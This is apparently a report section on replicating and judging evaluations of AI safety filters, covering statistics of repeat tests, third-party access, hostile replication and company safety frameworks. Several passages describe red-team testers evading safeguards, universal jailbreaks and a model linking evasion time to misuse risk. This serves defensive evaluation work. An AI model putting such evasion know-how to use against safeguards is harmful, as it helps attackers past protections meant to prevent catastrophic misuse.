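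A contract for "third-party testing" may not require any new test materials. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) repeat a list of three jobs for outside assessors from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Assessors can confirm that the developer's tests are sound, apply independent methods, or add capacity to the developer's own team. A buyer who reads that outsiders took part needs to know which of these jobs they did.

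### How shared errors reduce the value of a second test

Suppose two tests each estimate a filter's recall, and each estimate has an error with standard deviation σ. The error includes the effects of bad labels and unrepresentative prompts as well as sampling error. If the correlation between the two errors is ρ, then

variance of the mean of the two results = σ²(1 + ρ)/2.

Averaging the two results halves the variance if their errors are independent (ρ = 0) and doesn't reduce it at all if the tests share every error (ρ = 1). At ρ = 0.8, the average has a variance of 0.9σ², so the second test reduces the variance by only a tenth. With a σ of 4 percentage points, the standard error falls to 2.8 points when the tests are independent, but only to 3.8 when ρ is 0.8.

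More tests of the same kind hardly help, because their results are correlated. If each test result has variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, the mean of k tests has variance σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k, which never falls below ρσ². The same formula applies to prompts that share a template.

Two tests with the same flaws will also usually agree more closely than two independent tests, even though they give the buyer less information. The difference between the two results has a standard deviation of σ√(2(1 − ρ)), which is 5.7 points for independent tests and 2.5 points at ρ = 0.8. A buyer can't calculate ρ from one pair of results and has to estimate it from what the tests had in common.

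The effect is just as large when a test gives only a pass or a fail. Suppose a buyer starts with even odds that a classifier is good enough. A good classifier passes the test 90% of the time and a bad one 30%. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio,

where the likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the classifier is good, divided by its probability if the classifier is bad. For a pass this is 0.9/0.3, or 3. One pass therefore moves the odds from 1:1 to 3:1, which is 75% confidence. A second, independent pass moves them to 9:1, or 90%.

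If the second test shares the first one's flaws, a bad classifier that passed the first will probably pass the second. Suppose that among classifiers that passed the first test, 96% of the good ones and 80% of the bad ones also pass the second. The likelihood ratio is only 1.2, so a second pass raises confidence that the classifier is good from 75% to 78%.

| Second test | Confidence after a pass | Confidence after a fail |
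|---|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 90% | 30% |
| Shares the first test's flaws | 78% | 38% |

A failure is informative whether the developer or an independent tester runs the test. The developer's own repeat is worth running because it may reveal a problem cheaply, but if the filter passes again, a buyer should give that result little weight.

### The case for hostile replication

A tester can go further and try to prove the claim wrong. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes that anyone making a major safety claim should commission at least one independent, hostile replication. Successes support a claim that a system can do something. But a safety claim is that certain failures won't happen, even when somebody tries to cause them, and a long list of successes is weak evidence for that if nobody looked hard for failures. Navaie borrows Karl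 Popper's idea that a claim becomes credible by surviving severe tests. Researchers get little reward for breaking one another's published results, so such tests won't happen often unless somebody requires or pays for them.

In the Bayesian example, passing a harder test can raise the buyer's confidence more. Suppose a determined tester fails nine in ten bad classifiers and one in five good ones. The likelihood ratio for a pass is then 0.8/0.1, or 8. If a classifier has already passed one ordinary test, passing this one would raise the buyer's confidence from 75% to 96%, compared with 90% after a second ordinary test. Outside re-tests of published defences have also often found weaker protection than first reported, which supports some suspicion of reported results.

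Navaie has little evidence that such checks are rare. In a pilot study of ten papers on AI alignment, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study (one in which testers play the attacker) of its central claim. Navaie concludes that the practice can't be common, but the 95% Wilson interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the true rate could be more than one paper in four. Navaie also coded the papers alone. A larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders, is under way.

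Another problem is that the pilot counted only the checks a paper cites, and a bigger sample won't fix that. Other teams usually replicate a claim after it is published, so the original paper can't cite their work. The pilot is therefore better evidence that researchers publish claims before anyone has checked them than that nobody checks them later.

Asking developers to "commission" the hostile test also has a weakness, because it makes the tester a paid contractor. Two of Navaie's other proposals would help. Conferences and funders would choose some claims for outside verification by lottery, so developers couldn't steer testers towards their safest claims. Funders would also reserve 5–10% of their safety-research budgets for teams with credible plans to refute prominent claims. Navaie acknowledges that a company that accepts such scrutiny alone takes on burdens its competitors avoid,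 and treats the whole code as a proposal that still needs testing.

Before a hostile test, the tester and the developer should also agree on the number of attempts allowed, what the tester may know about the filter, and what counts as getting past it. They should report the result as resistance to attack, not as recall on ordinary traffic.

### What the tester needs

| What the developer provides | What the tester can do with it |
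|---|---|
| The complete service, through its normal interface | Count the requests that get through, without learning which safeguard stopped the others |
| The classifier alone, through an interface that returns scores | Measure recall and the false positive rate at every threshold |
| The threshold and policy wording in use | Test the setting that the claim describes |
| The original test items and labels | Look for wrong labels, near-copies and unrepresentative prompts |
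| Logs of the original test | Rescore the saved outputs and check the published figures |
| The classifier's weights, the numbers that define the trained model | Run a version that cannot change, on the tester's own computers |

A tester can measure recall without the weights, using an interface that returns scores from a fixed version of the classifier. But prompts sent this way reach the developer's computers, where staff could read them and later train on them. Having the weights lets the tester keep the prompts private and reuse them on the next version.

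Testers also need time. AISI described quick automated tests that take a few days to run, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting, and intensive tests that take several weeks. A tester who receives a filter three days before release has time for only a superficial check.

LatchBio, a company that makes data software for biologists, first tested safeguards by sending biology requests through closed interfaces to commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. It could see that a service had refused a request, but not whether an input filter, an output filter or another safeguard was responsible. LatchBio then ran six open-weight guard models on their own for *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, using 33 requests it considered dangerous and 40 from routine research.

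One of the six was Shieldstral, a classifier from the AI company Mistral that returns a score and leaves the threshold to the user. Because LatchBio had the scores, it could try every threshold. The strictest one it reports caught 24% of the dangerous requests and refused more than half of the routine ones. The AUC was 0.41, which is below chance. Someone testing a closed service that used Shieldstral might have noticed the low catch rate, but couldn't have told whether a different threshold would fix it.

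The evidence is weaker than the title suggests. LatchBio says Shieldstral's ranking is backwards, but with so few items the 95% interval for the AUC runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.54, which includes the 0.5 expected from chance. The test does show that the classifier separated these two groups poorly. LatchBio supplied the items and wrote the policy it gave Shieldstral. It acknowledges that the subject lay outside what some of the guards were trained to recognise. The test also wasn't a replication, because Mistral hadn't published a figure for this kind of content. Another team would have to repeat the test with its own items before a buyer could rely on the result.

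LatchBio also points out that testing one filter reveals little about a service with several safeguards. A test through the service's normal interface is the right way to check a claim that the whole service blocks harmful requests. A developer who wants to know which part failed, or a buyer who plans to use the classifier in another product, needs separate access to the classifier.

### NIST's tests on undisclosed data

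A tester can rule out most contamination by using items that no developer has seen. NIST (2026) has published a road map for AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), a voluntary programme built on this idea. Data providers give NIST a task and an original dataset that nobody else can obtain, and model providers submit their models. NIST runs the tests in a closed environment as a neutral third party, scores all the models in the same way and publishes the results with measures of uncertainty. Data providers learn how leading models perform on their own material, and model providers learn how their models compare with others.

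NIST launched AITE in July 2026 with three tests and results from a single model, and the first of four phases will add only a few more. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tasks, datasets and subject areas. According to its *FAQs*, the first three tests concern quantum dots, genomics and events in videos, so AITE doesn't yet provide evidence about safety classifiers. NIST warns against expecting scores to carry over to new data and tasks, and says that publishing them isn't an endorsement.

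The design would suit safety filters well. A company could supply labelled requests from its own service, and NIST could run several vendors' filters on them without showing the requests to any vendor. NIST says it protects submitted data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for sensitive material.

When test data is hidden, outsiders can't inspect the labels, so an error like the miscategorised prompts that Chouldechova and colleagues found in a published collection could go unnoticed for years. Developers can also inflate their scores on a hidden test by submitting many versions and keeping the best. The organiser can address both problems by letting a few trusted reviewers check the labels, limiting the number of submissions and replacing the items from time to time.

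### When the materials must stay secret

Developers can show the evidence behind a safety claim to a few outsiders in confidence, even when they have reasonable grounds for not publishing it. They often object that they can't, and publication does carry risks. A set of prompts that draws out dangerous answers could help criminals, and once published it could end up in training data and make later test results unreliable. Scores and thresholds could help an attacker find the filter's weak points.

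Vishwarupe and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure, each of which limits how strong a claim the evidence can support.

| Tier | Who sees the materials | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | A confidential panel or approved auditors; the public gets a summary and the reasons for secrecy | A strong but qualified conclusion |
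| Restricted | Nobody outside; the public gets the claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, and not a conclusion that a safeguard is adequate or a system ready for release |

The restricted tier is the most important part of the proposal. A developer may keep everything secret, but then can't use the result to justify release. For controlled materials, a panel of five to seven people would examine the evidence in a secure environment, without keeping copies, and publish a statement of 200 to 500 words on whether the evidence supports the claim. One qualified reviewer would be enough for materials that are confidential but not hazardous, such as a large set of ordinary prompts.

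In a hypothetical example, the panel accepts a claim about a model's safety but points out that the automated judge disagreed with the majority of human raters on about 8% of 200 sample prompts. The developer had acknowledged this error but had not accounted for it in the result. Someone who read only the published summary couldn't have worked out how much the error mattered.

The proposal applies only to papers at a single conference, and many developers announce filters in other ways. It also covers only claims about highly capable general-purpose models, so a test of a small stand-alone classifier might fall outside it. The pilot would review at most five papers per conference cycle, at an estimated 40 to 60 hours each. Vishwarupe and colleagues admit that few people are qualified to sit on the panel, and that some of them have links to the companies they would be reviewing. Most importantly,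 the panel reviews existing evidence and doesn't have to run a new test. Without one, it might find a bad label or an unjustified threshold, but it couldn't discover that the filter does worse on new prompts.

A new test of a closed system requires access, and developers worry that testers will leak or steal what they receive. Hurel and colleagues consulted 39 experts and rated the security risks of different kinds of access. They use three levels: black-box access, where the tester sees only outputs and basic documentation; grey-box access, which adds partial information such as the probabilities behind an output; and white-box access, which includes the weights and training data. They rate permission to modify a model's internals as the highest overall risk. They rate sending queries and seeing evaluation data as the lowest overall risks, although they consider queries a high risk for finding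 ways around safeguards.

A tester can measure a filter's recall and false positives by sending queries and receiving scores, and can check the first test from its items and logs, all without changing the model. The proposed precautions are mostly familiar from computer security, including passwords that expire, logged sessions, secure computing environments and agreements to destroy data afterwards.

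Some of these precautions conflict with keeping a test hidden. If the developer logs each session and reviews the queries, it will see the tester's prompts. The tester can either treat those prompts as used up, which is expensive, or run the filter in an environment that a third party controls. The RUSI report covers only closed frontier models, its risk ratings are indicative judgments, and it doesn't define how much access is "sufficient" for a proper test.

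### Payment, sponsorship and the right to publish

A developer can weaken an outside test without asking anyone to falsify a result. If it hires a contractor, the developer may choose the risks to test, the test items and the deadline, and the contractor knows it could lose the next contract if its report is harsh. Unpaid testers can face similar pressure if the developer decides who gets access to the next version.

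The right to publish matters at least as much. Suppose a developer pays for three independent tests like those in the Bayesian example and may publish whichever reports it likes. A good classifier will pass at least one of the three 99.9% of the time, and a bad one 65.7% of the time (1 − 0.7³), so the likelihood ratio for "at least one pass" is about 1.5 instead of 3. A buyer who starts from even odds and sees one favourable report should be only 60% confident that the classifier is good, compared with 75% if the developer had commissioned a single test and promised to publish the result. Selective publication would mislead the buyer even if all three testers were honest and competent.

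Sponsorship can affect the choice of questions even when it doesn't affect the answers. Google paid for the RUSI project, and staff from AI companies took part in its workshops. Hurel and colleagues disclose the funding and say that their views aren't necessarily Google's. Their report rates the risks of giving testers access in great detail but doesn't define the minimum that testers need. There may be good reasons for that emphasis, but it also suits a developer. The partnership between Artificial Analysis and NVIDIA calls for similar caution, and for more caution than the publicly built GuardBench does.

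Rules on conflicts of interest can reduce these problems. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose requiring panel members to step aside if they have received funding from the organisation within the past two years, written a paper with the authors within the past five, or held a significant investment in the company. Navaie also proposes that researchers disclose any special access that an outside replicator wouldn't get.

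For a single filter, the contract can protect much of the tester's independence. A company that has committed in writing to outside testing can still negotiate who chooses the prompts and who may publish. The contract should therefore let the tester choose the prompts, set a fee that does not depend on the result, and allow the tester to publish after a set delay, so that the developer can repair dangerous weaknesses first. It should also require the developer to disclose every other outside test of the same version, including any that the developer stopped early.

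## From repeated results to a deployment decision

A company with two test results can usually interpret them to support the decision it already prefers. It can average them, require one or both to meet its standard, or blame the less welcome one on bad luck. The company can remove most of these choices by working in a fixed order. It states the claim and the deployment standard, commits to an analysis, chooses the sample size, runs the repeat test, compares the results, and then decides.

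The filter in the earlier example caught 190 of 200 harmful requests in its first test. The company that wants to use it requires a recall of at least 90% for deployment.

### Fixing the bar and the analysis

A 90% bar could mean that the measured recall must reach 90%, or that the whole 95% Wilson interval must lie above 90%. The second rule is stricter, and it is harder to pass with a small test because the interval is wider. The company chooses the second rule, and the first result passes with an interval from 91.0% to 97.3%. The company also needs a limit on the false positive rate at the same threshold, but this example follows recall because recall is harder to measure.

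The plan also has to state whether the repeat must meet the required standard on its own or whether the company will pool the two results. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many labelled examples it takes to certify a safety gate, a system that acts only on outputs it considers reliable. They list four things to fix before drawing the sample: how the gate scores items, which groups get separate results, the order in which to try the thresholds, and the population the sample comes from.

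### How many items the repeat needs

The number depends on the question. If the company wants to know whether recall has fallen, it has to compare two uncertain figures. For a fall from p₁ to p₂, each test needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

harmful items. The 1.96 sets the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, and the 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 95% to 90%, this is 7.85 × 0.1375 / 0.0025, or about 430 items per test.

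Two tests of 200 items would detect that fall only about 48% of the time. The company can't enlarge the first test now, so the repeat would need about 1,110 harmful items to compensate.

Fewer items may be enough if the company only needs to show that the filter meets the required minimum. If true recall is 95%, a repeat with about 240 items has an 80% chance of putting the whole interval above 90%. If true recall is 91%, the same chance requires about 6,900 items. Priye and colleagues find the same pattern for precision, which uses the same arithmetic. To certify 90% precision with 80% probability, a gate with a true error rate of 5% needs 179 examples. Certifying fifty groups at once takes 450 examples per group at that error rate, and 13,407 per group if the true error rate in each is 9%. A company should therefore find out early whether its filter is likely to exceed the minimum by a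 wide margin, because a narrow pass may be too expensive to demonstrate.

All these figures assume unrelated prompts. If the prompts share templates, the company has to multiply the figures by the design effect. Suppose it can get only 200 unrelated new prompts for the repeat and accepts that the comparison will be weak.

### Comparing the two results

The standard comparison divides the difference between the two recalls by its standard error:

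z = (p̂₁ − p̂₂) / √( p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) ),

where p̂ is the recall in both tests combined. By convention, a z beyond 1.96 in either direction means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| Caught in the repeat | z | Repeat alone (95% interval) | Both tests pooled (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 190 of 200 | 0 | 95.0% (91.0% to 97.3%) | 95.0% (92.4% to 96.7%) |
| 182 of 200 | 1.6 | 91.0% (86.2% to 94.2%) | 93.0% (90.1% to 95.1%) |
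| 176 of 200 | 2.5 | 88.0% (82.8% to 91.8%) | Not pooled, because the results conflict |

A repeat that catches 182 is statistically consistent with the first test, while one that catches 176 is not. Consistency means only that the comparison found no significant difference. An equivalence test requires evidence that the true difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. With 182 catches, the 90% interval for the change runs from a rise of 0.2 points to a fall of 8.2, so the company can't rule out a fall of more than 5 points.

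Another common check gives a third answer, that the replication failed. It requires the first result to lie inside the repeat's confidence interval, and 95% lies outside the interval from 86.2% to 94.2%. This check ignores the sampling error in the first result. In *Evaluation of replication success*, van Aert, van Assen and López-Nicolás (2026) advise against it. They examined several such methods under conditions modelled on a project that replicated 274 findings in the social sciences, where the median sample was 218 in the original studies and 556 in the replications. At typical sample sizes, none of the methods could reliably establish whether a finding had replicated. Their results concern correlations, but a comparison of two recalls from 200 items each is unlikely to be more reliable.

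The company is therefore better off asking whether the filter meets the bar. The repeat alone doesn't show that it does, because 182 catches give an interval that reaches down to 86.2%. The repeat would have needed 189 catches. Even a filter with a true recall of 95% would catch fewer than 189 about 30% of the time, which is a good argument for a larger test.

In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026), a study of protections on AI assistants for biology, the protections still restricted risky requests more than matched harmless ones on tasks that the researchers had not used before. But the upper confidence bounds for the burden on harmless tasks were 51.8% and 40.9%, both above the 20% limit. A company that checked only whether the protections still distinguished risky requests from harmless ones would have counted this as a success.

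### When pooling misleads

With 182 catches in the repeat, the pooled result is 372 of 400. The lower end of its interval is 90.1%, which just clears the bar, and one more miss would have put it below. Pooling is legitimate if both tests measured the same thing and nobody selected the first result because it was good. If somebody did, pooling two tests of equal size removes only half of the inflation in the first result, but the interval narrows as if there had been no inflation.

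In the earlier example, all 20 settings have a true recall of 90%. If the developer reports the best of their independent scores as the first test, and an outside team honestly repeats that setting's test on 200 new prompts, the pooled interval will lie above 90% about 20% of the time. This would happen only about 2% of the time if the developer had chosen the setting in advance. In either case, the interval from the repeat alone will lie above 90% less than 2% of the time.

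van Aert and van Assen (2017), in *Examining reproducibility in psychology*, work through a similar problem. An original study of 80 people finds an effect of 0.490, just inside the usual limit for statistical significance, and a replication with 160 people finds 0.164, which isn't significant. Ordinary pooling gives 0.270, which is significant. After correcting for the fact that researchers tend to replicate only significant findings, the estimate is 0.103 and no longer significant. In their worst case, with no true effect and an original study about three times as large as the replication, pooling declared an effect 55.1% of the time, when the rate should have been 2.5%.

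Their correction assumes that the first result had to pass a significance test, so a developer who picked the best of several settings can't apply it directly. But their argument does apply to a company that repeats only the tests its filters pass, because that company has already selected good results, even if it hides nothing. Requiring a pass hardly changes the average score of a very good filter. One with a true recall of 97%, for example, would clear this company's bar on 200 prompts about 98% of the time. The inflation is larger for a filter near the bar, which is also where a company is most tempted to pool its results.

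A sensible rule is to pool the two results only if the developer fixed the setting before the first test and the plan for the repeat allowed for pooling. Otherwise, the repeat has to meet the deployment requirement on its own. With 182 catches, then, whether the company can deploy depends on how the developer obtained the first result.

### When a repeat is worth its cost

A repeat pays for itself if

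p·d·L > C + (1 − p)·f·D,

where

- p is the chance that the claim is false,
- d is the chance that the repeat detects this,
- L is the loss from deploying on a false claim,
- C is the cost of testing and delay,
- f is the chance of wrongly failing a good filter,
- D is the cost of doing so.

The left side is the loss the company expects to avoid. The right side is the cost of the test plus the expected cost of rejecting a good filter by mistake.

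With p = 0.25, d = 0.7 and f = 0.1 from the earlier Bayesian example, and with L = 100 and D = 20, the left side is 17.5 and the mistaken rejections cost 1.5, so the repeat is worthwhile if C is below 16. If the second test shared the first one's flaws, d would fall to 0.2 and f to 0.04, and the repeat would be worthwhile only if C were below 4.4.

The rule also shows which claims aren't worth testing again. With the other values unchanged, even a free repeat does more harm than good once p is below about 2.8%, because nearly all the filters that fail it are good. This assumes that the company acts on every failure. If it investigates failures first, f is lower.

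Nobody knows p or L precisely, so the rule is most useful for ranking claims. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, outside assessors sometimes rerun whole sets of tests, but more commonly they repeat results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a decision threshold. This practice fits the rule well because surprising claims have a higher p, safety-critical claims have a higher L, and a small error is enough to make a claim near a threshold false. The Forum also warns that a comprehensive replication takes a lot of time and computing, and that assessors often struggle to get a near-identical version of the model and full records of the first test.

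### Turning a filter's strength into an estimate of risk

The rule needs a value for L, which recall alone doesn't provide. A 90% threshold is also arbitrary unless somebody can connect it to harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has proposed a general procedure for judging protections against misuse, and a worked argument that connects such a threshold to harm.

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps to developers:

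1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which people they have to stop and under what assumptions.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop users from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, some keep certain people out altogether, and some keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that the safeguards are good enough, for instance from attacks by testers or from fixed sets of prompts.
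4. Plan regular reassessment, since new ways around the safeguards will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, and write down the justification.

In the third step, AISI considers it important that third parties either collect evidence or assess what the developer has collected. In the fifth, it sees value in letting them criticise the justification and in publishing a version of it with sensitive details removed. A replication by an outside team would be evidence under the third step, and the fourth step would determine when to repeat it.

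*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) follows these steps for an imaginary developer. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. This one argues that an AI assistant with safeguards adds less than a fixed amount to the expected harm from amateurs who attempt something catastrophic.

Experts first write a set of harmful requests that represents the route to that harm. Hired testers then try to get answers to the requests, using any wording and order. The developer grades each answer from 0 to 1 by how much it helps compared with what the unprotected assistant would have given. For each tester, the developer plots a curve of requests fulfilled against time spent evading the safeguards. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban, and the developer adds this to the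 time spent evading the safeguards.

The next step turns time into risk. If people make a attempts a year, and each success does damage D, the expected annual harm is

R = a·D·∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. The assistant's contribution is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant at all. (The printed formula for the case without an assistant uses the success curve of the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.) Safeguards lower R by making the same progress take longer. If someone needs r requests, would make Q a day without safeguards, and needs E(r) extra days to evade them, then

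p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q).

This example uses invented figures to show how repeating an evaluation can change this estimate. Ten people a year make an attempt. Each needs 60 answers from the assistant, at two a day, and anyone who gets all 60 has a 10% chance of success. Without any assistant, there would be an average of 0.02 successes a year, and the developer will accept at most 0.05 more.

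| Situation | Days needed | People who persist that long | Successes a year | Added by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 30 | 40% | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Safeguards, first test: one day to evade them per request | 90 | 5% | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Safeguards, repeat: half a day per request | 60 | 15% | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The second group of testers is twice as fast as the first, so the estimated contribution more than quadruples and exceeds the limit. How much it rises depends on how many people would give up between day 60 and day 90, which no test of the filter can measure.

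Recall affects this calculation by changing how many tries an attacker needs. If rewordings succeed independently, the average is 20 tries at 95% recall, 11 at 91% and about 8 at 88%. Real attackers can do much better by finding a universal jailbreak, a method that works on nearly any request. The first answer is then slow to get, but the rest take almost no effort, so a static recall figure may be a poor predictor of E(r).

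The argument assumes that the imaginary developer deploys only if the estimated risk is below the limit, keeps testing after release, and fixes any emerging problem or restricts access within a month. To check that a month is soon enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. In their example, risk took three months to exceed the limit because the attempts take a long time. They call the one-month deadline arbitrary and acknowledge that it would be too long for harms that need only a few requests.

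The testers' incentives are better than in many paid evaluations. They own no shares in the developer and earn more if they get past the safeguards, and some are members of the public who are paid only if they succeed. But the developer still runs the programme. Much of the remaining evidence is only "expert assessment", including the evidence that the requests are representative and that the risk model is cautious enough. Clymer and colleagues describe their risk model as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. I would use its output to see which assumptions a decision depends on, and an outside reviewer should examine those assumptions first.

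### What to do when the results conflict

If the repeat catches only 176 of 200, the two results differ and the new one falls below the bar. The company should first compare the labels, versions and settings to look for a cause. If it finds no error in the repeat, it has five main choices.

**Holding deployment** is the right choice if the company planned to remove another protection and rely on the filter instead, or if the harm would be severe and hard to reverse. The company needs to set a condition for ending the hold, such as a third test in which the filter catches at least 400 of 430 new prompts, which would put the whole interval above 90%. It also has to limit the number of further tests.

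A company can narrow the use it claims for the filter. Suppose the filter caught 143 of the 150 prompts that were single messages (95.3%) but only 33 of the 50 that came from long conversations (66%). The company could then limit its claim to single messages. Because it noticed the difference after seeing the results, it needs to test the narrower claim separately. It also has to switch off long conversations or protect them another way. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* similarly recommends judging safeguards separately for each major form in which a company offers a model.

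The company can lower the classifier's threshold to raise recall if it can tolerate the extra false alarms. If it uses prompts from the repeat evaluation to choose the new threshold, it needs fresh prompts to measure how the classifier performs at that threshold.

**Another protection could catch some of the requests the filter misses.** At 88% recall, the filter misses 120 of 1,000 harmful requests a day. A second check that catches 60% of those would leave 48, for a combined recall of 95.2%. The 60% rate has to be measured on requests that the first filter missed, and the repeat evaluation produced only 24 of them, too few for a good estimate.

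**The company can deploy in stages**, starting with a small group of users to limit the damage if the lower figure is right. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* credits Anthropic with giving selected companies and government agencies early access to a model with strong cyber capabilities, so they could fix weaknesses before a wider release. SecureBio calls this an ad hoc success that depended on one company's choice. When Anthropic released a later model, Fable, to the public, officials who doubted its safeguards had to improvise. A staged release works better if the company decides beforehand which results would let it move to the next stage and which would make it return to an earlier one.

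### Delay, expiry and monitoring

Repeating an evaluation before deployment can delay useful protection. If a service with no filter receives 1,000 harmful requests a day, a filter with a recall of only 88% would block 880 of them, so waiting two weeks for a repeat would let through about 12,000 requests that the filter could have stopped. When a filter adds protection and its false alarms are tolerable, the company should usually switch it on and repeat the evaluation at the same time. The delay matters much less when the company wants to use the filter as a reason to relax an older safeguard, because keeping that safeguard for two more weeks costs money or causes inconvenience but doesn't expose anyone to more harm.

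An evaluation result can also soon become outdated if the underlying model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied filters that read a language model's internal activations. They set each filter's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model and left the filter unchanged. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest rise was from 1.01% to 15.12%. On a service with a million harmless requests a day, that would mean about 151,000 false alarms a day instead of about 10,000. The AUC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 comparisons, so a company that checked only the AUC would have missed the changes in the false positive rate.

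This is a reason to make repeat evaluations easy to run. Shire and Kim restored the false positive rate in all nine comparisons of their first phase by resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts, without any new labels. Someone has to protect the stored set from contamination, though. When 1% of a set of 1,000 prompts was harmful, the reset filter caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. The company also has to run its labelled harmful prompts again, because resetting the threshold changes recall too. Filters that read only the text of a request don't depend on the main model in this way, but the traffic they receive can still change.

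*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guard model in commercial use that goes through a similar check at every update. The developers measure its F1 on the new kind of traffic and its largest drop in F1 on any earlier kind. They train each version afresh from the same base model, so they can discard a bad one and return to its predecessor. A full outside replication at every update would be excessive. It is more realistic to run a quick internal check each time and a new replication after a large change or a failed check.

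As a replacement for the repeat, monitoring after release works well for false alarms, because reviewers see the flagged requests and can count the harmless ones, but missed requests are much harder to find. In the million-request example, a filter with 95% recall leaves 50 harmful requests among about 989,000 that it doesn't flag, or roughly one in 20,000. If staff read 10,000 random unflagged requests a day for two weeks, they would find about 7 misses at 95% recall and 17 at 88%. After reading those 140,000 requests, they could probably tell which recall the filter had, but by then a filter with 88% recall would have let through around 1,700 harmful requests.

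Good monitoring weakens the case for a repeat because the company can withdraw a bad filter sooner. If monitoring reduces L in the cost rule from 100 to 20, the repeat is worthwhile only if C is below 2. For spam or mild abuse, that may justify releasing the filter without a repeat and monitoring it. When one missed request can do irreversible damage, monitoring barely reduces L, and the company needs the second result before it relies on the filter.

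## What developers, buyers and governments do in practice

Outsiders take part in many evaluations of AI systems, but it is hard to find cases of them replicating a result that a developer has already reported. A vendor can describe any of the activities below as "third-party testing", but only the last one checks the vendor's figure.

| What outsiders do | Example, for a filter with a claimed recall of 95% | What a buyer learns about the 95% |
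|---|---|---|
| Get access | The vendor gives a university an account two weeks before release | Nothing yet |
| Audit procedures | An auditor checks that the vendor kept its test records and followed its release rules | The vendor followed its procedure, which may be a poor one |
| Run a new test | A contractor attacks the filter for a week and finds two ways past it | Very little, because the finding neither confirms nor contradicts a recall figure |
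| Replicate a stated result | A second team labels new requests under the same policy and measures recall at the same threshold | Whether the figure holds |

No one seems to have counted how often stated results for safety filters are replicated. Navaie's pilot found no cited replication in ten alignment papers, but ten papers are too few to establish a rate. The other evidence is indirect and comes from companies' written promises, their reports on particular products, and rules that governments have written or proposed.

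### What twelve companies promise

A frontier safety framework is a policy describing how a developer of highly capable models will identify and limit catastrophic risks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies for SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. They used 65 weighted criteria in four areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. A score of 0% means the framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% that it covers part of it in little detail, and 50% that it covers it moderately well with important gaps. Tentative wording such as "we may consider" scores lower than a firm commitment such as "we will". Two researchers did the first scoring, and two others reviewed every score.

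One criterion covers whether third parties replicate the company's tests of what its models can do, and another covers whether they replicate its stress tests of safeguards, which include filters. Anthropic scored 50% on both, OpenAI 25% on both, and the other ten companies between 0% and 10%. All twelve scored 0% on a commitment not to interfere with what outsiders find. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, so replication is a weak point even in documents that are generally weak.

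Anthropic's 50% is a grade for a written commitment, not the share of its tests that outsiders replicate. A company may invite outside replication without promising it, and it may also break a promise. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results. The scores also don't measure quality, so a company that promises an outside audit would get credit for the promise even if it then picked an incompetent auditor.

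The frameworks' vague risk thresholds also limit what a replication can show. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company should state how much risk it accepts and then pair each level of danger with a measurable level of protection. A filter's recall at a given false positive rate would be a natural measure. But all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining the risk they accept, and many of their thresholds use words such as "severe" without a measurable condition. If a company reports 95% recall but never states what recall it needs, an outside team that measures 88% can show that the reported figure was wrong, but not that the filter failed the company's own standard.

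Some of the scores are already out of date. Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment had closed, so its 50% score applies to a superseded version. Anthropic had also published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, which the assessment did not cover. xAI removed capability thresholds from its framework between the draft and the final version of August 2025. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions had weakened commitments without a clear explanation, so a reader has to check which version a score refers to.

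Several makers of downloadable guard models are also missing from the twelve companies, including Mistral (Shieldstral), Alibaba (Qwen3Guard) and IBM (Granite Guardian). The scores therefore can't help a buyer choose between these three filters. Mistral had promised in 2024 to publish a framework but had not done so by the time of the assessment. Alibaba had neither promised to publish a framework nor published one.

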